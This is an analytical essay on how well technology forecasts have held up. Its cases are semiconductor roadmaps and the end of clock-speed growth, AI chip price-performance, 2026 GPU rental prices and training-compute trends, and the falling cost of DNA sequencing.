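A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control electrode, the gate, passes a threshold. If engineers lower the supply voltage, they have to lower the threshold too, or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor below its threshold still leaks some current. At room temperature, this leakage falls at best tenfold for every 60 millivolts below the threshold. Shrinking the transistor doesn't change this limit, which comes from the thermal energy of the electrons. Lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts multiplies the leakage by at least ten. Current also leaks through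 the insulator under the gate. By the early 2000s this layer was only a few atoms thick, and electrons passed through it by quantum tunneling.

Neither leak was tolerable in chips with hundreds of millions of transistors, so voltages almost stopped falling. The power a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × clock speed. Each transistor in the next generation has 0.7 times the capacitance and 1.4 times the clock speed, so at a fixed voltage it uses as much power as before. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the heat per unit of area doubles. If the clock speed stays the same, the heat per unit of area still rises by 40%.

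Clock speeds stalled because cooling could not keep up with the heat. The 2007 edition of the roadmap lists typical processor power as steady at about 120 watts because of the cost of packaging and cooling. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) attributes the stall to heat, and above all to leakage. Intel released a 3.8-gigahertz processor in November 2004, and ten years later no standard commercial processor ran twice as fast.

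In 2013, ITRS projected that the supply voltage of fast transistors would fall from 0.86 volts that year to 0.64 in 2028, while the half-pitch of logic fell from 40 nanometers to 7. Under Dennard scaling, the voltage would have fallen to 0.15 volts. Designers used the extra transistors to add parallel processor cores. AI chips, an extreme case, run at about 2 gigahertz, and their performance per dollar has kept improving although their clock speeds have not risen much.

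### The shrinking clock forecast

Until 2000 the roadmap projected that clock speed would double with every generation. Dennard scaling supplied only a factor of 1.4. Another 1.4 came from dividing the chip's work into shorter steps, so that fewer transistors had to switch one after another in each clock tick. This second source was limited from the start, because a clock pulse can't be shorter than six to eight delays of a standard small circuit and every extra step adds overhead. The length of a step had gone from about 32 of these delays to about 25 in one generation.

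The roadmap's engineers recognized this in 2001 and removed the second source from their forecast. They kept the first, which gave growth of about 17% a year. The 2005 edition still used that rate, a year after clock speeds had stalled. The 2007 edition cut the rate to 8%, citing the recent slowdown and a limit on power use. ITRS cut it again in 2011, to 4%, and kept that rate in 2013.

| Edition | Forecast growth | Growth over 15 years |
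|---|---|---|
| Up to 2000 | doubling per generation | 32-fold or more |
| 2005 | about 17% a year | 10-fold |
| 2007 | 8% a year | 3.2-fold |
| 2011 and 2013 | 4% a year | 1.8-fold |

The 2011 edition of the roadmap cut the clock speed forecast for 2024 from 16.6 gigahertz to 6.2. Intel's fastest desktop processor of 2024 could reach 6.2 gigahertz, though only in short bursts and on one or two of its cores, so the 2011 forecast was about right if those bursts count. But the 2013 edition raised the starting point without changing the growth rate, and forecast 8.8 gigahertz for 2025.

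Company forecasts were worse. In April 2002 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, predicted 30 gigahertz by 2010. His figure was close to an extrapolation of past growth. Clock speed rose 150-fold in 16.5 years, from 16 megahertz for the 80386 in October 1985 to 2.4 gigahertz for the fastest Pentium 4 in April 2002. That is about 35% a year, and eight more years at that rate would give 27 gigahertz. The 2011 roadmap lists 3.6 gigahertz for 2010, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of about 7.5.

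The error formula for a random walk with drift was fitted to costs, not speeds, but it gives a rough idea of how surprising this was. Assume a forecast eight years ahead from 16 years of data, the volatility typical of such fast-improving technologies (K of 0.25), and Farmer and Lafond's higher value of 0.63 for the correlation between shocks. The chance of a shortfall this large is then about 4%. But a forecaster who relied on a dozen independent trends, each with a 4% chance of failing like this, would have about a 40% chance that at least one would fail.

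The formula also assumes constant drift, but clock speed grew by only about 2.5% a year over the next 20 years. A forecast updated in 2008 by averaging in the last few years would still have been far too optimistic.

### Obstacles that everyone knew about

None of the physics was a surprise. Dennard warned in a 1974 paper that the current below the threshold would not shrink with the transistor. In 1995 he and two colleagues published guidelines for the next ten years, concluding that neither leak would cause serious trouble until about 2004. That date proved very accurate. In 1999 Fred Pollack of Intel showed a chart comparing processors' heat per unit of area with that of a hot plate and a nuclear reactor.

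Engineers did not know in advance which problems they would solve. The 2001 roadmap suggested that chips might need a new insulating material by about 2005 to stop current from tunneling through the gate. A layer of such a material can be thicker and still control the transistor just as well. Intel began selling chips with one in 2007, after research that had begun in the mid-1990s, so engineers reduced this leak roughly on schedule. New transistor shapes have improved control over the other leak but have not removed the 60-millivolt limit.

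In 2001, both leaks were on the same list of obstacles, and nothing in it showed that engineers would solve only one of them. The number of obstacles was also a poor guide to when scaling would end. According to the 1999 roadmap, a wall could stop progress at 100 nanometers by 2005, and the 2001 edition moved the date up to 2003. Processors with 90-nanometer features went on sale in 2004. According to Semiconductor Engineering, people predicted the end of lithography with ordinary light in 1977 and again in 1986, but manufacturers were still using it in 2014. The same article describes a chart from about 2004 on which the share of working chips seemed to be falling with each generation after 180 nanometers. Five generations later, manufacturers considered the 28-nanometer process a good one.

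Pessimists were wrong about density because there were many ways to fit more transistors on a chip: shorter wavelengths, printing one layer in several passes, better layouts, new transistor shapes and, for memory, stacking. If one was late, another could make up for it. Raising clock speed meant either lowering the voltage or producing more heat, and once both had reached their limits, no other method offered gains on the same scale.

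### Items that came early, late or never

The roadmap also gave dates for particular inventions, and these were far less reliable than its density trend.

| Item | Roadmap date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors with a raised fin (FinFETs) | 2015 | Production announced in 2011 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography for processors | 2015, in the 2011 edition | Volume production in 2019 |
| 450 mm wafers | 2015–16, in the 2011 edition | Abandoned |

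Extreme-ultraviolet lithography prints with light that has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, compared with 193 nanometers for the machines it was meant to replace. A speaker at a 2014 panel recalled hearing in 2002 that it was the next big thing, Semiconductor Engineering reported. In 2011 the consensus was that memory makers would adopt it in 2013 and processor makers in 2015. In 2013 ITRS still listed weak light sources, slow coatings and defective masks as problems. Manufacturers kept increasing density by printing one layer in several passes with the old light, at greater cost. In one model in the 2011 ITRS edition, the number of masks for a processor peaked at 65 if the new machines arrived in 2015, and at nearly 80 if they arrived two years later.

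The case for larger wafers was purely economic. A wafer is the disc of silicon on which manufacturers make many chips, and a 450-millimeter disc has 2.25 times the area of the standard 300-millimeter one. In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer of chips, announced plans that would have led to production in 2015 or 2016. In 2011 five companies pledged $4.4 billion to the effort. By 2013 the roadmap's date for high-volume production had slipped to 2018, and the industry then gave up on the larger wafers. The main reason, according to a panelist quoted by Semiconductor Engineering in 2014, was that they would save little, because about 80% of a wafer's cost came from tools that process it area by area and so take longer on a larger one.

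The 450 mm wafer plan shows that a forecast can fail even with a published schedule, the support of the largest companies and billions of dollars behind it. The companies had less reason to carry out the plan once it no longer promised to save money, whereas every new generation of denser chips still had customers willing to pay for it.

### Targets or predictions?

Defenders of the roadmap can reply that its clock-speed figures were never predictions. ITRS wrote that the document was "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should focus. It also wrote that figures in red were only warnings, and that it would be a serious mistake to assume every number was on track to be achieved.

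A roadmap target that is too low leaves suppliers unprepared, while one that is too high wastes some research money. The chip industry may well have preferred the second mistake. If so, the roadmap's targets should be higher than its writers' median forecasts, and actual results should fall short of those targets more often than they exceed them.

But this defense is not enough. The same 2011 edition of the ITRS described its tables as "current best estimates" of when each technology would be introduced, and said that where solutions were known, it was reasonable to use the targets as guidelines for forecasting. *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (Gargini 2023), an editorial by the chairman of the IRDS, goes further and describes the IRDS as "a set of predictions". It is also hard to see how 17% a year was a useful target in 2005, when clock speeds had already stopped rising and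 the roadmap's engineers had known about the heat problem for years.

The other reason is that the density figures were targets too. If a missed clock-speed target doesn't count against the roadmap as a forecast, a density target that the industry met shouldn't count in its favor. If we score both, which is fairer, the roadmap forecast density well and clock speed badly. Its editors corrected the clock-speed numbers only after it was clear from the products that they were wrong.

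Gargini gives the roadmaps more credit. In his editorial, he counts the end of the traditional silicon gate, which he dates to 1997, as one of four crises in the industry's history, and argues that the roadmap provided leadership in resolving it. The roadmap did call for the new materials and transistor shapes years before they arrived. But Gargini, as the roadmap's chairman, is not a neutral judge of its influence.

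### Density today

The 2013 edition's tables ran to 2028, so its density forecast for 2025 can now be checked. ITRS had already slowed its forecast pace by 2013, and expected the number of logic gates per square millimeter to double every three years, a 16-fold rise between 2013 and 2025. It forecast 64 million gates per square millimeter for 2025, or about 257 million transistors at four per gate. In early 2025 the research firm TechInsights estimated about 313 million transistors per square millimeter for TSMC's newest process, N2, and about 238 million for Intel's newest, 18A. The counting methods differ, but the forecast was close.

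The roadmap did much worse on SRAM, the fast memory on processor chips, which uses six transistors for each bit. It forecast a memory cell of 0.019 square micrometers for 2020, and TSMC's cell that year measured 0.021. For 2025 it forecast 0.006, but cells in the newest processes still measured about 0.02, roughly three times as large.

Chips contain both kinds of circuit, so the whole chip now improves more slowly than its logic. TSMC says its N2 process, which entered volume production in late 2025, makes a typical chip about 15% denser than the previous process did. It promises about 20% more logic density from the generation it plans for 2028. At 15% to 20% per generation, density takes four or five generations to double, or roughly a decade.

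Manufacturers have kept the number of transistors per product rising by joining several pieces of silicon in one package, as Nvidia did with Blackwell. Gargini expects growth to come from both denser chips and larger packages. But the customer pays for each piece of silicon, so joining two doubles the number of transistors without making each transistor cheaper, whereas doubling the density used to lower the price per transistor too.

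## The price and quantity of computing used for AI

The cost of a transistor now falls slowly, but AI computing kept getting much cheaper through 2025 because chips and methods improved in other ways. AI runs mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at the same time. Chip designers added circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and AI developers learned to work with shorter, less precise numbers. Developers also bought many more chips. The computation available for training depends on both price and quantity, and neither has changed as smoothly as its average rate suggests.

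### What a dollar of chips buys

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. The 90% interval runs from 36% to 66%.

For each of 24 chips, the researchers multiplied the peak speed on the specification sheet by the length in bits of the numbers the chip was working with. One 16-bit operation therefore counts as much as two 8-bit operations, and a chip that gets faster only by using shorter numbers earns no credit. Then, for each quarter, they computed:

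performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Chips that sell in large numbers affect the result most. The table applies this formula to Epoch AI's quarterly data and sets the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip before the Blackwell generation, equal to 1 at its 2025 price of $26,000.

| Quarter | Spending on AI chips (billions of 2025 dollars) | Blackwell's share of spending | Performance per dollar |
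|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2023, fourth | 15.5 | 0% | 0.89 |
| 2024, second | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| 2024, fourth | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025, second | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025, fourth | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024 and roughly doubled each year after that. Almost all of the faster growth came from buyers switching chips. The first Blackwell chips offered nearly twice the H100's performance per dollar, and within a little over a year they and their successors accounted for four fifths of spending. Once most buyers had switched, growth slowed again, to about 2% in the last quarter of 2025. Part of this pattern comes from Epoch AI's method, which assigns every chip except the H100 a single price for its whole sales life and so misses any discounts or surcharges on those chips.

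The 49% comes from a line fitted to all 12 quarters. Farmer and Lafond's random walk uses only the first and last values, and would give 40%. Three years include just one big change of generation, so neither figure would be very reliable alone, but longer records give similar rates. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 of 2016 and is about 200 times as fast. That is 37 times the performance per dollar in nine years, or 49% a year. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years and release prices every 5.03 years, which together imply that performance per dollar grew about 41% a year.

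All of these figures use peak speed, which real programs rarely reach. A chip also has to move numbers in and out of its memory, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Programs that spend their time waiting for memory have gained much less than 49% a year. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's own chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, so the chips look like better value than they would be to an outside buyer.

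### Rents rose in 2026

Many developers rent chips by the hour. When chips are plentiful, the rent of an old chip should fall about as fast as new ones improve, because customers can switch. If new chips improve by 49% a year, the same work costs a third less each year. Rents followed this pattern for a while. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor citing an index from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the H100's rent fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026, a drop of about a third a year.

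The fall in rent had already ended by February. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the hourly rent for an H100 on a one-year contract, which is lower than the rent for short periods, rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. In November the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 reported in *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) that the H100's rent had risen by nearly 60% in a year.

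Rental prices for the B200, a Blackwell chip, also rose, but two indexes differ on how much. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) compares them over the three months to early December. Ornn's index rose 40%, from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour, and SemiAnalysis's index rose 20%, from $5.52 to $6.62.

The level of rents is just as uncertain. In mid-October, the median advertised rent for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, 29% above the $2.74 in an index of completed rentals, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A forecaster who switched measures from one year to the next could easily get the change in rents wrong.

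### Why rents and performance per dollar can move apart

The H100 did not become worse or more expensive to build in 2026. A $26,000 chip costs its owner about 74 cents an hour when the price is spread over every hour of four years. The rest of the rent covers the server, the building, the electricity and the owner's profit, which grows in a shortage.

Competition from better chips normally limits that profit, but only when customers can get those chips, and in early 2026 they often couldn't. SemiAnalysis found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, so people who wanted Blackwell chips bid for H100s instead. Solar panels went through a similar shortage in the 2000s.

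Some of the rise reflects real costs. SemiAnalysis estimates that contract prices for two common kinds of memory were on course to reach four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, so some cloud companies delayed or dropped new data centers, which worsened the shortage. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate that memory makes up 30% to 40% of the cost of building an AI chip, up from under 20% two generations earlier. Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025, so it does not cover this increase. Performance per dollar may well have fallen below the 49% trend in 2026, even when measured by purchase price.

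Renting an H100 for an hour cost nearly 60% more in November 2026 than a year earlier. Had rents followed the trend, it would have cost a third less. The actual price was about 2.4 times the trend price, a gap equal to a little over two years of progress at the trend rate. Developers who had bought their chips or signed long contracts lost much less.

Whether the shortage will last is unclear. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus and falling rents. But Сизов quotes a manager at the index provider Ornn who saw only one dip in its data, after the US restricted remote access to chips for Chinese users, and rents in early December were well above their September level. According to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, the B200's rent for immediate use rose 28% between May and November, while its rent on two-year contracts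 rose only 14%. This suggests that customers expect the shortage to ease, although prices on long contracts may simply adjust more slowly.

CME Group (2026), which runs futures exchanges, announced plans for contracts on the future rent of H100 and B200 chips, which may soon give forecasters a better guide. If people trade them, the contract prices will be a public forecast of rents, made by traders who lose money when they are wrong.

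Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that the price of tokens, the small units of text for which AI companies charge, fell sharply in 2026 while rents rose. Phillips attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. The cost of computing and the price of AI can therefore move differently, and the trend in one is a poor guide to the trend in the other.

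### Two old forecasts of brain-scale hardware

Moravec estimated in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, and expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. Kurzweil put the requirement at 10^16 calculations per second in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020.

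At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, according to Epoch AI, or about 88 billion 16-bit operations per second. A thousand dollars in 1998 had the buying power of about $2,000 today, and $2,000 buys roughly 1.75 × 10^14 operations per second. By this measure, computing reached Moravec's threshold at about the end of 2024, in the middle of the decade he named. The price and speed of Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for games, imply about the same date. It went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, with a peak speed of about 10^14 operations per second.

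Moravec deserves credit for this, with two qualifications. First, an instruction on a 1998 computer could be any step of any program, while a GPU reaches its peak speed only when it can perform the same operation on thousands of numbers at once. Second, the threshold is no longer met for some buyers. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices rose 35% in three months in the autumn of 2026.

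Kurzweil's forecast failed. In 2005 dollars, $1,000 now buys about 1.45 × 10^14 operations per second, about a seventieth of what he expected for 2020. At a growth rate of 49% a year, it would reach his figure in about 2036, about 16 years late. Counting 8-bit operations instead would bring that date forward by 1.7 years. The two forecasts differ partly because Kurzweil's threshold was 100 times higher. He also believed that progress was speeding up. In his account, the doubling time for computing per dollar had shrunk from three years early in the twentieth century to about one year. AI chips have since doubled their performance per dollar about every 1.7 years.

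Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, the late 2020s, may still prove more accurate than his hardware forecast, because developers did not wait for brain-scale computing to cost $1,000. The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At $26,000 each, they would cost $39 billion. Moravec and Kurzweil forecast the price of computing but said much less about how much of it a single company would buy.

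### How fast training computation has grown

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. They thought the trend might well continue for a few years.

Growth in the computing used for the largest AI training runs was already slowing. The largest run on the chart, for the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, used roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP in 2017. GPT-3, one of the largest models of mid-2020, used about 3 × 10^23. A doubling every 3.4 months would have raised the record nearly 700-fold over those 32 months. Extrapolation therefore missed by a factor of several hundred in less than three years, which is far worse than Kurzweil's miss after adjusting for the forecast horizon.

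Amodei and Hernandez attributed the growth to projects using more GPUs. Until about 2014 most projects used between one and eight. From 2014 to 2016 large projects used 10 to 100, and after that new methods let developers split the work among many more. Researchers were catching up with what their institutions could already afford, which they could do only once. In 1975 Moore noticed a similar source of growth and lowered his forecast.

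A budget check would have shown the same problem. With chips improving by 49% a year, computing can grow 11.5-fold a year only if spending grows about 7.7-fold. At that rate, the cost of a run would have risen from $1 million in 2017 to about $95 trillion in 2026, most of what the world produces in a year.

Later estimates are lower and much closer to each other. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), found that the computing used to train models had doubled about every six months since 2010, which is fourfold growth a year. Epoch AI's later estimates are similar, at 4.2 and 5 times a year. Epoch AI now estimates that computing for the top five language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. At OpenAI's old rate, it would have grown about a million-fold over the same period.

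Epoch AI also projected the trend forward in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), which concluded that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that electric power would be the tightest limit. A run of that size needs the equivalent of about 26 million H100s if it lasts nine months and the chips average a third of their peak speed. Based on construction plans, Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Reaching 26 million by the end of 2030 would then require growth of a little under twofold a year. The world's purchases of AI computing have grown faster than that, at 2.5 times a year since 2024, so the projection still looks reasonable.

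### Why GPT-5 used less computation than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 scored higher on most tests but probably took less computation to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in how developers use computation.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In post-training, it practices on tasks, and the developer reinforces successful attempts. Before 2024, nearly all the computation went into pretraining. Then OpenAI and others found that much more practice on math and programming problems produced models that reason at length before answering, and that this improved performance far more cheaply than a larger pretraining run did. OpenAI used a very large pretraining run for GPT-4.5,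 but for GPT-5 it started from a smaller model and gave it more post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have increased post-training computation until the total passed GPT-4.5's. But that would have required more practice tasks and more experiments to find out what worked at that scale, and the company was competing to release quickly. Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more computation.

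The case shows a weakness of training computation as a measure. It counts every FLOP equally, although a FLOP of post-training then improved models much more than a FLOP of pretraining. Ranking models by training computation would have put GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. The trend for the whole frontier is more reliable than the trend for one company, because other developers were still increasing the size of their largest runs. Final training runs also account for only part of developers' computing. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs of its released models.

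Chip sales avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on how a developer divides its training. But they combine computing used for training with computing used to serve customers, and their growth has been less steady. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown by a factor of 2.5 each year since. Extrapolating the 2023 rate for two more years would have produced a forecast nearly six times too high.

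### Two years ahead, but not ten

Epoch AI estimates that a data center using a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. Before it opens, its owner has to secure land and electricity, order the chips and usually arrange loans, and many of these steps leave public traces. A forecaster in December 2026 can therefore estimate the largest data centers of 2028 by looking at those that companies have already begun to build.

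Rental contracts also make demand visible well ahead. SemiAnalysis describes AI companies reserving whole clusters for four or five years, often before the clusters are built, partly because cloud companies use the contracts to get loans. *GPU云服务掀涨价潮*, an article by 赵 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, cites one investor's account that customers of the cloud company Nebius are booking chips for the first half of 2028. By that account, Nebius can now see demand more than 24 months ahead, up from about 18.

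These plans can still change. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers say some startups are quietly trying to pass reserved capacity on to others. A company short of credit may delay a site, and governments can restrict where chips go. But such changes usually alter a two-year forecast by less than a factor of two, because most of the money is already committed.

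Forecasts ten years ahead cannot rely on counting construction sites, and current trends run into hard limits over that period. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent on AI chips at a rate of about $240 billion a year. If the computing power they buy keeps growing 2.5 times a year while performance per dollar grows 49% a year, spending has to rise by about 68% a year. After ten years it would reach about $42 trillion a year, more than a third of current world output.

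Growth in the largest training runs would have to slow even sooner. Their computation grows fivefold a year. Longer runs account for a factor of 1.4, so the number of H100-equivalents in use at once grows about 3.6-fold a year, while new chip capacity grows only 2.5-fold. Epoch AI's sales data imply that the world bought the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s in 2025, and the largest data center now holds about a tenth of that number. If that share keeps rising by 43% a year, a single site would need a whole year's output in a little over six years, leaving none for other developers or for serving customers.

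## The cost of reading DNA

Sequencing DNA means reading the order of its chemical units, or bases. A human genome has about 3 billion of them. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), sequencing one genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and $525 in May 2022. If the cost had fallen at the pace of Moore's law, the usual comparison, it would still have been about $78,000 in 2022. Most of the difference arose from 2008 to 2011. A forecaster who extrapolated the cost trend in 2007 would have expected far too little progress, and one who did so in 2012 far too much.

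### What the curve counts

The institute's famous cost curve is a calculation, and few of its points record what anyone paid for a human genome. Every three or six months, the sequencing centers that the institute funded reported their spending and how much DNA they had read. Until 2009 most of that DNA came from other species. The institute worked out the cost per megabase (a million bases) and then estimated:

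cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 × coverage

Coverage is the average number of times the machines read each base. In October 2005 a megabase cost $767 and the institute assumed 6-fold coverage, which gives $13.8 million for a human genome. Real projects could cost more, because they took years and paid the higher prices of earlier quarters. The dog genome, which is about as large as ours and was published in 2005, cost roughly $30 million, according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*.

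NHGRI's cost estimates include labor, chemicals, utilities, overhead, initial data processing and the cost of the machines spread over three years. They leave out quality control, project management, developing new methods, and all later analysis, including assembling the pieces and finding how a person's DNA differs from other people's. A hospital that wants a diagnosis has to pay for that analysis too.

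The definition of the reported cost also changed twice. Until about 2004 it included some development of technology and software, and after that it covered only production. The cost per genome halved between October 2003 and April 2004, and some of that drop may come from the new accounting.

The change in 2008 was larger. The institute had assumed 6-fold coverage for the older method, Sanger sequencing, which reads stretches of 500 to 600 bases. The new machines read only 75 to 150 bases at a time, so the institute raised the coverage to 10-fold for a single report in January 2008 and to 30-fold after that. It also began to assume that a finished human genome was available as a reference. A computer can align each short piece to the reference by finding where it matches, which is much easier than assembling a genome from nothing. For this reason, Wetterstrand and LoTempio remark that the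 $1,000 genome "is really the $1000 alignment".

The change in coverage makes the fall look smaller. Between October 2007 and April 2008 the cost per megabase fell 26-fold, from $397 to $15, but the cost per genome fell only about fivefold because each genome needed five times as much reading. The reliance on a reference makes the fall look larger, because the cheaper product is also inferior.

People often start the curve at the $2.7 billion the United States spent on the Human Genome Project, which produced the first human sequence. That figure also includes mapping, the genomes of other organisms and research on ethics. NHGRI estimates that the first sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Starting at $2.7 billion instead of $95 million makes the fall look nearly 30 times larger than consistent accounting would show.

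### Three different rates

In *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand list the cost for each reporting period. Each rate in the table below is calculated from the first and last values of its stretch.

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 35% | 20 months |
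| January 2008 to January 2012 | $3.1 million | $7,666 | 78% | 6 months |
| January 2012 to May 2022 | $7,666 | $525 | 23% | 32 months |

Some published figures for the later years are wrong. Wetterstrand and LoTempio's table gives $4,046 for May 2016 and $562 for May 2022, but its entries from May 2016 on are shifted by three reporting periods, and two values from 2015 appear again in 2016. Their cost per megabase for May 2016, 1.3 cents, implies about $1,170 per genome, which is close to Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's $1,176. For 2022, DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs*, which uses the institute's dataset, gives $525 rather than $562.

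The first period looks like a steady exponential trend. Engineers kept improving the same method, and Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand credit large centers with savings from scale, sample preparation and the use of chemicals. But if the accounting change explains the sharp drop around the start of 2004, the underlying pace was slower. From April 2004 to October 2007, costs fell 26% a year, a little slower than Moore's law.

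Costs fell unevenly in the last period. They fell about 17% a year until April 2015, then dropped from $4,211 to $1,363 in a single quarter, and fell about 13% a year afterward. That quarter accounts for about two fifths of the decade's progress, measured in orders of magnitude. Wetterstrand and LoTempio attribute the drop to Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, a set of machines that used largely the same chemistry as before but ran far more of it in parallel.

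### Why the new machines changed the rate

In Sanger sequencing, a chemical reaction copies a piece of DNA many times and stops each copy at a random base, which carries a colored label. A machine then sorts the copies by length in a hair-thin tube and reads the colors in order. Each piece needs its own reaction and run through a tube. A human genome at 6-fold coverage takes about 33 million such readings. Automation can make each reading cheaper, but the number of readings still grows in proportion to the amount of DNA.

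Second-generation machines fix millions of DNA fragments to one surface and copy them all together, one base per cycle. In the common version, each new base gives off a colored signal, and a camera records the whole surface in each cycle. The same chemicals wash over every fragment, so a cycle costs about the same whether the surface holds 10 million fragments or 100 million. Engineers could therefore cut the cost per base by packing fragments more densely, enlarging the surface or improving the camera. A genome at 30-fold coverage needs about 900 million short readings, which share chemicals and machine time.

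As a result, the institute's centers read nearly three times as much DNA in the three months to October 2008 as they had from 2001 to October 2007.

This break was visible before it appeared in the curve. 454 Life Sciences launched its sequencing machine in 2005, according to Labiotech's *The past, present, and future of genome sequencing*. In 2007 researchers sequenced the genome of James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure. Physics Today's *IPF 2010* (2010) reports two estimates of the cost, $1 million and $2 million. The curve stood at $7 million to $9 million that year because the institute excluded the new machines until January 2008. Someone following the machines would have had a year or two more warning than someone following only the curve.

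### Two extrapolations, both badly wrong

A forecaster who extended the trend since 2001 in October 2007 would have predicted a cost of about $1.2 million per genome in January 2012. The actual cost was $7,666, so the forecast would have been too high by a factor of about 150. On the old trend, the cost would not have reached $7,666 until late 2023, almost 12 years later than it did.

Under Farmer and Lafond's error formula, a miss this large is very unlikely. The six yearly changes up to 2007 have a volatility of about 0.18, which gives a typical error of a factor of 1.9 after four and a quarter years, using the higher value for correlated shocks. Their fitted line predicts a volatility of 0.34 for a technology improving this quickly, which raises the typical error to a factor of 3.3. Even with that larger error, a miss by a factor of 150 would occur about once in 100,000 forecasts if errors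 followed a bell curve. The formula assumes that future shocks will resemble past ones, but the six years of data covered only improvements to one method, with no switch to a new one.

Suppose the forecaster starts again in January 2012, using data from the four years since the new machines arrived. The forecast for May 2022 is about 0.15 cents per genome, but the actual cost was $525, about 360,000 times as high. The forecaster would have expected the cost to fall to $525 in October 2013, but it first fell that low in November 2020, seven years later.

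The second miss is far larger than the first but should have been less surprising. Four years of history is very little for a ten-year forecast, and the declines in those years were extremely uneven. Costs fell by a factor of 13 in 2008, 5 in 2009, 2.2 in 2010 and 2.7 in 2011. With that much variation, the error formula gives a typical error of a factor of about 500 either way. The forecast should have stated that the data gave almost no information about 2022. Dropping the two fastest years helps only a little, since the last two alone give a forecast of 67 cents.

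People in the field made the same mistake. In October 2010 Physics Today reported that sequencing costs seemed to be dropping tenfold a year, with no sign of slowing. Suzanne Wakelin of Illumina predicted a $1,000 genome within a couple of years. By then the decline had slowed to a factor of 2.4 a year, and two years later the institute put the cost of a genome at $6,618.

### Would Wright's law have done better?

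Wright's law appears to fit this history very well. The cost per genome fell by about 40% for each doubling of the centers' cumulative output in the first period, 46% in the second and 41% in the third. A forecaster in January 2012 who used the rate from the previous four years, and knew in advance how much DNA the centers would read by 2022, would have predicted about $330, which is too low by a factor of only 1.6.

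But the fit is largely a result of the institute's budget, which gave its centers between $60 million and $150 million a year from 2005 to 2020. When the budget is roughly fixed, halving the cost doubles the output, so cost and cumulative output will roughly follow a 50% learning curve whatever made the cost fall. Output grew about a thousandfold in the four years after 2007 because sequencing had become cheap, so nobody could have forecast the output without first forecasting the cost.

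### The targets of 2004

The institute had also published targets beforehand. In February 2004 its parent agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), invited grant applications under two programs. NIH's *Near-Term Technology Development for Genome Sequencing* (2004) set a goal of a $100,000 genome in about five years. A parallel call set a target of about $1,000, which NIH thought might take as long as ten years. In October, NHGRI (2004) announced the first grants, worth more than $38 million, to 11 teams working on the first goal and seven on the second.

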